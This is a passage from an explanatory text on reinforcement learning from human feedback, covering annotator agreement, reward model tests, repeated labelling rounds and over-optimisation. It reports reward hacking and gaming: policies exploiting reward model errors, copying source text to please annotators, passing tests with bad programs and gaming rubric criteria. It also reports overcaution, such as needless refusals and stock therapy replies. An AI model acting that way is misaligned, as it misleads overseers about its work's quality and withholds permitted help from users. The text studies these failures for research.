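A weak preference in the reward can still become a strong one in the policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by exp(0.32/β). This factor is 1.4 when β is 1, but over 600 when β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs. If the two answers started out equally likely, the optimal policy with β at 0.05 would give the hedged one 99.8% of the time, although 40% of the pool strongly prefers the other.

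One judgment per person can't show whether the pool is divided. If everyone in the pool chose the hedged answer 58% of the time, the totals would be the same, and two people picked at random would still agree 51% of the time. If each person judged the same pair twice, people in the divided pool would repeat their choice 82% of the time, compared with 51% in the uniform pool.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people judge answers. People compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, repeating 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones. The sample is small, but they changed about a third of their choices even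 though nobody was better placed to judge these answers.

### Agreement rates

Researchers more often measure agreement between different people, but their designs differ so much that the raw percentages are hard to compare. Random guessing produces 50% agreement with two options and 25% with four. The last column of the table corrects for this by subtracting the guessing rate and dividing by the largest possible improvement over guessing, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. For example, 60% agreement with four options becomes (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.47.

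Three of the datasets are recent. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 pairs of responses. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave each sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the samples and only two agreed on 53%, so any two annotators agreed 57% of the time on average. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

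| Work | Options | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Researchers with annotators, on positive tone | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | Researchers with annotators, on summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
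| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 2, taken from rankings | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 2, taken from rankings | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 2 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 0.26 |
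| *TaP* | 2 | Annotators with each other | nearly 80% | 0.60 |
| *SocialArena* | 4 | Annotators with each other | 57% | 0.42 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2 | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.43 |

After the correction, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020, but their agreement with annotators rose from 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.54 after they began to supervise the annotators closely. Anthropic's lower figure is consistent with its decision not to select crowdworkers for agreement.

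### What agreement shows about quality

Annotators may disagree because they are careless or because the choice is hard. The researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy, 80% on the easiest comparisons, and 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Two responses from one policy often have similar strengths and faults, so agreement can fall during a project even if the annotators are as careful as before. Agreement also varies by subject. The experts who compared research reports agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts.

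High agreement does not show that the judgments are right, because people who use the same shortcut will agree. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked summaries for accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. In *TaP*, language models acting as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for humans. The models may have applied the criteria more carefully, or similar training may have given them the same habits. One model matched human labels about 90% of the time, which favours the first explanation, at least on those samples.

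Agreement also looks high when almost every item gets the same label. If two annotators each approve 95% of responses at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time, although neither can tell a good response from a bad one. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each annotator uses each label, and here it would be zero. *PairPref* (2026) likewise notes that agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions.

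Developers can raise measured agreement by removing conflicting judgments before they calculate it. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after dropping outlying judgments and the pairs that divided annotators most. For the previous dataset in the series, they give 0.878 after similar filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept all the annotations in an earlier version of that previous dataset and found a kappa of only 0.389. That version derived preferences from separate ratings, so filtering may not account for the whole difference. A kappa calculated after filtering describes the data a reward model learns from, but it can't show how much the original annotators agreed.

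### Whether averaging removes the noise

People often respond to worries about noisy labels by saying that errors cancel out in a large dataset. If every annotator answered randomly 20% of the time, a true preference of 73% for A would appear as 68%. The estimated reward gap would shrink from 0.99 to 0.77, but A would still have the higher reward, and enough comparisons would give a precise estimate of the smaller gap.

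Stiennon and colleagues' data partly support this reply. When they took the majority of three annotators instead of a single judgment, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the annotators' errors had been independent and equally likely on every pair, it would have risen to 81%. Some of the shortfall probably came from pairs that several annotators misjudged, and some from the researchers' own inconsistency. Even so, the researchers preferred to spend most of the annotators' time on new pairs. They also found that the reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but that the low-confidence labels were still worth including.

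Averaging fails when the errors point in the same direction. Suppose 55% of annotators would prefer "No, probably" after careful thought, but a shared habit, such as trusting confident answers, reduces this to 45%. In a sample of 100 people, chance moves the result by about 5 points, so the better answer might still win. In a sample of 10,000, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the worse answer is almost certain to win.

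### Judgments without a stable preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotations don't measure preferences. They distinguish four cases. A person may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. A person may construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. An answer may result from a fault in the task or from careless reading. Finally, an answer may express a genuine preference, perhaps a weak one.

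To separate these cases, they propose checking whether people give the same answer later, when the wording or order changes, and across items that involve the same value. These checks can't detect when people consistently interpret a question differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Both contain ratings, so the results may not fully apply to comparisons. In PRISM, they examined 44 cases in which the same person had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One annotator had given a model's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The percentages cover only cases with large changes, so they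 don't measure how common such changes are among all annotations.

*PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the second dataset, treats disagreement about harm as informative. Its annotators rated prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts they thought made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

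Averaging worked for one of the pairs but not for another. The first pair asked how to find weaknesses in a closed-source app. About 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes almost cancelled out. The second pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share, 24%, made large changes, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording had shifted ratings in the same direction, so recruiting more annotators would not have removed the difference. It's debatable whether the reactor prompts were equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power. If they weren't, some of those changes were reasonable.

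Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency when they found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation in random groups of that person's ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average.

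These results are good evidence that the choice of annotators matters when only a few people judge each prompt, and that inconsistency isn't always neutral noise. They are weaker evidence that the excluded annotators were unreliable. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones may look inconsistent on this measure. The simulation drew five annotators for each prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 labels, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Some labels therefore change whenever the pool does, and repeating the simulation with a randomly chosen half would show how many. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

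Their cheapest proposal, which doesn't depend on that question, is to have annotators judge 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would show how stable the preferences are before anyone decides what to filter.

### How many comparisons are needed

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much the reward model has to learn. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 to train GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or a descriptive style. Using 20,000 brought almost no improvement, as judges preferred the resulting model to the one trained with 5,000 only 52% or 53% of the time. The researchers used 60,000 for summaries.

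Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the reward model's size raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1. At that rate, gaining another 10 points from data alone would require more than 500 times as many comparisons.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* needed far fewer comparisons because it used an existing language model to analyze the answers. In one version, that model scored each pair of answers on 12 features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers then only had to learn how much weight people gave each feature. Using 291 pairs on which people had strong preferences, they predicted the choices of people left out of training 72.8% of the time, compared with an average of 58.8% for several general-purpose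 reward models.

Comparisons can't reveal a preference for an answer that annotators never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values people wanted responses to express. But when they drew four responses from the same model, only 15% of sets included at least one that expressed traditional values. When they asked a single model to write four responses that represented diverse values, 60% of sets did. Models trained on such sets learned different groups' preferences better than models trained on responses sampled independently from 21 models.

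### Testing a reward model

The basic test of a reward model is how often it scores the preferred response higher in comparisons held out from training. The largest of Stiennon and colleagues' main reward models, trained on Reddit posts, agreed with annotators on 66.5% of comparisons of news summaries, while the annotators agreed with each other on 66.9%. InstructGPT's developers also tested reward models on annotators whose labels were not used in training. The models predicted these annotators' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels were used, so most of what the models learned was not specific to individual annotators.

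*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. That limit holds only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If they were instead split in the same proportion on every pair, 71.4% agreement would mean that 83% of them preferred the more popular report. A model that always chose that report would then match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time. The system in the paper reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the comparison with 71.4% suggests.

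An average can also hide particular weaknesses, so Stiennon and colleagues tested for some of them separately. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for example by changing who had left a relationship, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When annotators made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When those edits also shortened the summary, the figures were only 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.

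Developers can also check whether the gaps between scores are the right size. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Anthropic's 2022 reward models were well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness. When trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, they were slightly underconfident, meaning people chose the higher-scoring response more often than the gaps predicted.

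Public benchmarks can compare reward models from different developers, but they soon stop being useful. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench in 2025 because the best models scored above 95% and some of its questions gave the answer away. In its mathematics questions, for example, the correct responses put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it under a heading, so a model could score well by checking the layout. They used RM-Bench instead, where their model scored 82.4% and the previous best had scored 70.1%. All these tests use existing responses, but the policy will later write new ones that earn higher scores, sometimes by exploiting the reward model's errors.

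### Keeping the disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. After setting aside pairs with only slight preferences or ties, they found opposed choices in 39% of the MultiPref dataset and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these cases and assigned each one or more causes. The most common was response length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or unclear requests, which training annotators better would not remove.

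Bradley–Terry reward models trained on MultiPref didn't reflect how much annotators disagreed. A model trained on the majority choice for each pair gave the preferred response an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and its predictions were about as confident when they were divided. Training on every individual choice made the predictions less confident overall, but still didn't distinguish the divided pairs from the others.

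*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) surveys several proposed kinds of reward that keep more of the disagreement between annotators. The simplest to describe is a separate reward for each group or person. In the shop example, this would recover the gaps of 2.20 and −2.20. But the developer needs to know which group each annotator belongs to and, later, which group the user belongs to.

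A reward model can instead predict an average and a spread for each response. For the two shop groups together, the gap would have an average of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 2.15, and the developer could see from the large spread that the groups were split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that such models were better at picking out pairs that divided annotators. However, if the rewards follow normal distributions, comparisons determine only the ratio of the average gap to its spread. An average of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 predicts the same choices as an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding coarse labels, such as good, normal or bad, as fixed points. An existing reward model or language model can supply these labels.

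*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a set of reward functions that should split over each pair of answers in the same proportion as the annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer the hedged answer, about 60% of the reward functions should score it higher. The method requires at least two independent judgments of each pair, but many public datasets have only one.

Even three judgments may be too few. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies labels for hateful and offensive posts, points out that when one person disagrees with two others, that person may hold a different view or may have misread the post. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at least ten judgments for each of more than 2,582 sets of responses. Ten people can show that opinion is divided, but telling a 58% preference from an even split would take about 150 people.

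A richer reward doesn't guarantee a more varied policy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity still fail if they end up selecting one target from several acceptable answers. A policy could avoid this by asking users what they prefer or by following preferences they have already stated. But if a user just asks whether the shop is open on Sunday, the developer still has to decide whether the model should hedge, even knowing that 40% of people would rather it didn't.

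## Repeating the cycle of sampling, labelling and training

After training changes it, the policy begins to write responses unlike any the annotators compared. The reward model still scores these responses, but some of the scores will be badly wrong.

Suppose the policy in the shop example can also write longer answers, and the reward model has learned a slightly wrong rule that gives one point for "No" and one for every "probably". An answer of "No" followed by ten "probably"s scores 11. If the reference policy writes that answer once in 100,000 times, it is likely to be missing from the 10,000 responses in 5,000 comparisons, in which case no annotator can reject it. Yet training raises its probability to 15% when β is 1, and to more than 99.9% when β is 0.5, according to the formula for the optimal policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the term amplification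 for this effect, in which an error that is rare under the base model becomes common because training favours it.

The remedy is to show annotators responses sampled from the new policy. With β at 1, the strange answer would appear about 1,500 times in the next 10,000 responses. Annotators would reject it, and a reward model trained on their choices would give it a low score.

### The cycle and its choices

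One round has five steps:

1. The policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators compare the responses.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the earlier ones and train a new reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward model's scores.
5. Annotators compare the new policy with the old one, and the developers decide whether to start another round.

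In offline collection, developers gather all the comparisons before reinforcement learning starts, usually using responses from the reference policy. In fully online collection, sampling, labelling and training run at the same time, and annotators always see responses from a recent policy. Many developers work in batches, an approach between the two.

Developers also choose which version of the policy to sample. The newest version writes the responses that the reward model currently overrates, so human judgments of them are especially useful. But reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, and annotators have little basis for choosing between two nearly identical responses. Including responses from older or differently trained versions adds variety.

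The clearest reason to stop repeating the cycle is that annotators no longer prefer the new policy to the old one. The reward model's score is a poor guide because it usually keeps rising even then.

### OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues tried both offline and online collection in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence, and annotators picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In two other tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts or news articles.

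For online collection, the researchers trained a reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times along the way, each time on all the comparisons so far. After a fraction f of the training, the program required

N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − f)²)

comparisons, where N₀ is the number at the start and N is the final total. Three-quarters of the new comparisons therefore had to arrive by the halfway point. If the annotators fell behind, training paused.

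Collecting comparisons online made no difference to style. Annotators preferred the policies trained with 5,000 offline comparisons to the original model 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. They preferred the same policies to those trained with 5,000 online comparisons 50% and 48% of the time, respectively. A likely reason is that a language model already distinguishes cheerful text from gloomy text, so the reward model had little to learn.

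For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons and concluded that online collection mattered. The paper's introduction reports that annotators preferred the online policy 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. Chance may have affected even these figures. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 comparisons won only 40% of the time against one trained with 30,000, so results evidently varied a good deal between training runs.

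The summaries were mostly copied text. The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It was selective about what it copied. It opened with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi". Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on human-written summaries.

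Copying may have been the easiest way to satisfy the instructions, which told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. That doesn't explain why annotators preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but their suspected shortcut of looking for copied sentences might. If so, extra rounds could only have reinforced copying, because the same people were asked to judge in the same way each time.

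One run went wrong because the researchers introduced a bug while reorganising the code, which reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving annotators a way to stop training, like the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line.

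In the shop example, reversing the reward while keeping the policy close to the reference would raise the probability of the worst answer, "Yes, certainly", from 18% to 41%. Every response would still read normally, so a fluency check would not reveal the problem.

### From continuous collection to weekly batches

Ziegler and colleagues decided that fully online collection was not worth the trouble. A fault in one part of the system broke all the others. By the time Scale AI, which managed the annotators, identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Scale also included test questions with known answers, but these used the original model's responses, which became easier to tell apart from the rest as the policy changed. The researchers planned instead to collect one batch, train on it, and then collect the next.

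*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same process at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness used a 52-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. For the next 52,000, a reward model usually picked the best of 16 responses before crowdworkers saw them. The last 22,000 used policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

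They trained a new policy each time instead of continuing to train the last one. They also offered crowdworkers several versions at once, partly to keep the responses varied and partly to compare the versions.

Bai and colleagues tested whether newer responses helped by training two policies on equal amounts of data. One used the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence than Ziegler and colleagues had, but some of the benefit may have come from the best-of-16 stage. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, and the test doesn't separate the effect of better judgments from the effect of better responses.

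Comparisons get harder as the policy improves. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's open chat models, reports a similar trend over 14 weekly batches with more than a million comparisons. The share of pairs that annotators called "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, while the share they called "significantly better" fell. It takes about 20 judgments to tell a 73% preference from an even split, but about 400 for a 55% preference. Each round therefore needs more labels than the last to provide the same information, which is another reason to stop.

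Meta tried to keep the responses different enough to compare. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), Llama 2's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from different versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes taking the two responses from two different models, some of which were stronger at particular skills such as code. Some annotators also edited the response they had chosen to produce a third, better one.

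Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model can learn from any pair of responses, good or bad, while DPO trains the policy on the responses themselves, and older ones came from weaker models. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that outsiders couldn't fully reproduce Anthropic's and Meta's rounds because the companies had not released all their data, models and training details, and it gives a recipe that others can follow.

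### Over-optimisation

Within a single round, too much training can raise the reward model's score while people's real ratings fall. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and checked the results against the large model's score, which they treated as the true one.

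The true score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a sets how fast the score rises at first and b how soon the errors catch up. For picking the best of n responses, it followed d(a − bd). The researchers found the second formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

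With reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. The table uses made-up values of 1 for a and 0.5 for b. Its last column uses Gao and colleagues' estimate for developers who cover the same total distance in two equal rounds, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model for the second.

| d | True score, one round | True score, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
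| 2.7 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 5.0 | 0.98 | 2.71 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |

With one round, a developer who trained until d reached 7.4 would have a policy no better than the original, although the reward model's score would have risen roughly in proportion to d. In general, using k rounds instead of one adds b × d × log k to the true score. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The falling accuracy of Anthropic's reward model gives some reason to doubt that assumption, and Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate.

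They offer two explanations for the gap between the scores. One is that picking high-scoring responses favours those whose scores are too high by chance. If a reward model's random errors vary as much as the true quality does, only half of any gain in its score is real. The true score still rises, though, so errors like these can't make it fall, at least if they follow a normal distribution. The other explanation is that the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, such as the ten "probably"s. This is probably why the true score falls. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the comparisons, but a policy can learn to write answers so long that extra length makes them worse.

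Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty did no more than stopping training earlier would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. A more serious limitation is that their true score came from another reward model, so the curves leave out the additional damage done when annotators themselves prefer the wrong thing, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators did.

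### What researchers have found since

The problem also occurs without a reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies trained with DPO and similar methods get worse as they move further from the reference policy, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. DPO's implied reward comes from the same limited comparisons, so it can also be wrong about unfamiliar responses.

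Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best gain in true score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. A larger K helps only until it reaches about log M, and beyond that point the policy risks over-optimising. The researchers tested the part about M with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

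Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons add little. Going from 5,000 comparisons to 60,000, the numbers Ziegler and colleagues used for style and summarization, would raise the best possible gain by only about 14%. But the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing their quality, and the experiments took every response from one fixed policy. In repeated rounds, earlier judgments have already improved the policy that writes the next responses. The formula therefore limits the gain from offline collection, but does not show how much further new rounds could go.

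Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes averaging the scores of several reward models so that errors unique to one model count for less. Averaging won't remove an error that all the models learned from the same annotators.

### Signs to watch for

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training the policy on only one model's scores. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This test can miss errors that both models share, so the researchers also had crowdworkers compare policies from different stages of training. The policies improved, but by less than the reward model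 predicted.

Warning signs also appear in the responses. The statistical review lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) adds needless hedging and refusals, such as a Llama 2 chat model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means closing a program. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty and rewarded text that a classifier rated as positive, and the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!".

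Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the assistant and chosen the more harmful of its two responses. The policy could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but little about what a good reply to a sensitive question looks like, and a stock reply scored very well. Its harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more prompts that asked for help.

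### Why other people should judge the result

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the annotators who trained it. Their high rating shows that the policy has learned what they reward, which may include their shortcuts. The 96% win rate that Ziegler and colleagues reported over human-written summaries is misleading without the fact that their policy copied from the source text.

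New annotators, such as those who judged InstructGPT's outputs but produced none of its training data, help if the problem is one group's taste. But people with the same instructions and few minutes per item will probably take the same shortcuts. Finding the copying required comparing the summaries with their sources, which is a different task from choosing the best of four summaries. In the shop example, a useful judge would look up the opening hours instead of deciding which answer sounds better.

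The developers aren't ideal judges either. Ziegler and colleagues often rated responses themselves because they trusted one another to do it carefully. But they felt uneasy about publishing results from their own ratings, and did so only for the accuracy check.

Lambert and Calandra describe the general problem as a mismatch between the reward model's accuracy, the reward the policy achieves, and the policy's performance in evaluations. Developers tend to assume these three move together, but each can improve without the others. If the same people or model supply both the reward and the evaluation, the policy's reward and its evaluation results will agree, but only because they share the same errors.

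### What people still do in 2025 and 2026

Language models and programs can now supply some of the judgments behind the reward, which changes what people have to provide.

| Source of the reward | What people provide | What scores each new response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons of responses | A network trained on the comparisons |
| Written principles | The principles | A language model that applies them |
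| Rubric | Criteria for each prompt, unless a model writes these too | A language model that marks each criterion |
| Checkable answer | Problems with known answers, or tests for a program | A program |

Developers of reasoning models already use checkable answers for mathematics and code. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that tests cover only some of what a program should do, so a policy can write a bad program that passes them all.

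Rubrics extend automatic scoring to questions without a single right answer, such as medical advice. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met. For the shop, a rubric might give two points for matching the posted hours and one for admitting any doubt, so a correct answer that doesn't mention the model's uncertainty would get 2/3. Written principles can be used in a similar way. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called QA-LIGN that turns a constitution, or list of principles, into questions for grading responses.

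These rewards can be over-optimised too. Yang and colleagues, several of them at Scale AI, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used rubrics written by doctors to grade the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A judge that was consistently too strict or too generous could not produce these opposite trends.

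The researchers suspected that the policy was learning easy ways to satisfy criteria that appeared in many rubrics, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem well organised. So they left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

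The stronger judge wasn't used for training because it costs 20 times as much as the weaker one, and the policy writes 16 responses to every prompt at every step. Paying people to mark all those responses would be far less practical. People can still write the criteria and check samples of the judge's marks. They are also needed to check whether the stronger judge is right, since it is only another language model.

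Developers still pay for human judgments, as OpenAI's Project Lily shows. But the number of people hired doesn't show how much of the reward comes from them. A company could use the same ratings to train a reward model, check an AI judge or evaluate a finished policy, and the ratings would be the direct source of the reward only in the first case.

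## Measuring how the trained policy differs from the predictor

A developer who saves the network after each stage of training has three models to compare: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the policy after reinforcement learning. Comparing the first two shows what copying examples changed, and comparing the last two shows what the reward changed. Many published tests leave out one of the three models, and many recent ones use rewards from a program that checks the output instead of rewards learned from people.

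### Which answers people prefer

The most direct test is to ask annotators which model's responses they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, whose reward came from human rankings. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers prompted GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples before each request, that figure fell to 71%.

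InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. This comparison isolates the last stage of training, unlike the one between the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the full-size GPT-3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.73 points and 73.4% to a gap of 1.01, which leaves 0.72 for supervised fine-tuning. By this estimate, the reward contributed somewhat more than the written examples, if all three models fit on a single scale. The last stage also included some ordinary next-token training, but that made little difference to preferences.

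The prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, since most came from people using its earlier versions. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. The results also held among the unscreened annotators, who had supplied no training data.

A win rate doesn't show what improved, so the annotators also checked for specific faults. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the response should come from the prompt, they found invented content in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits more often, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

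The effect on toxic language depended on the prompt. When prompted for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that instruction it did no better, and when prompted for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. The training had evidently made the model follow instructions more closely, whatever the instructions were.

### Requests unlike the training data

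InstructGPT could write a story in French and answer questions about code, even though more than 96% of its training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues picked these examples by hand. They also noticed that the model sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 judged each summary against a human-written one. The policy trained with reinforcement learning did better than the supervised model on both kinds of text, but both models did worse on news by about the same amount, so reinforcement learning had not made the skill transfer better.

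The results were different for instruction following. On a test set of requests that each contained several steps, the policy's performance dropped much less than the supervised model's. On an easier set of unfamiliar requests, the drops were about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when requests differ most from the training data, which might explain why users like models trained this way, but one difficult test set is weak evidence for this. Also, the supervised model had learned from answers written by an OpenAI model, so the test doesn't show how a model trained on people's answers would have done.

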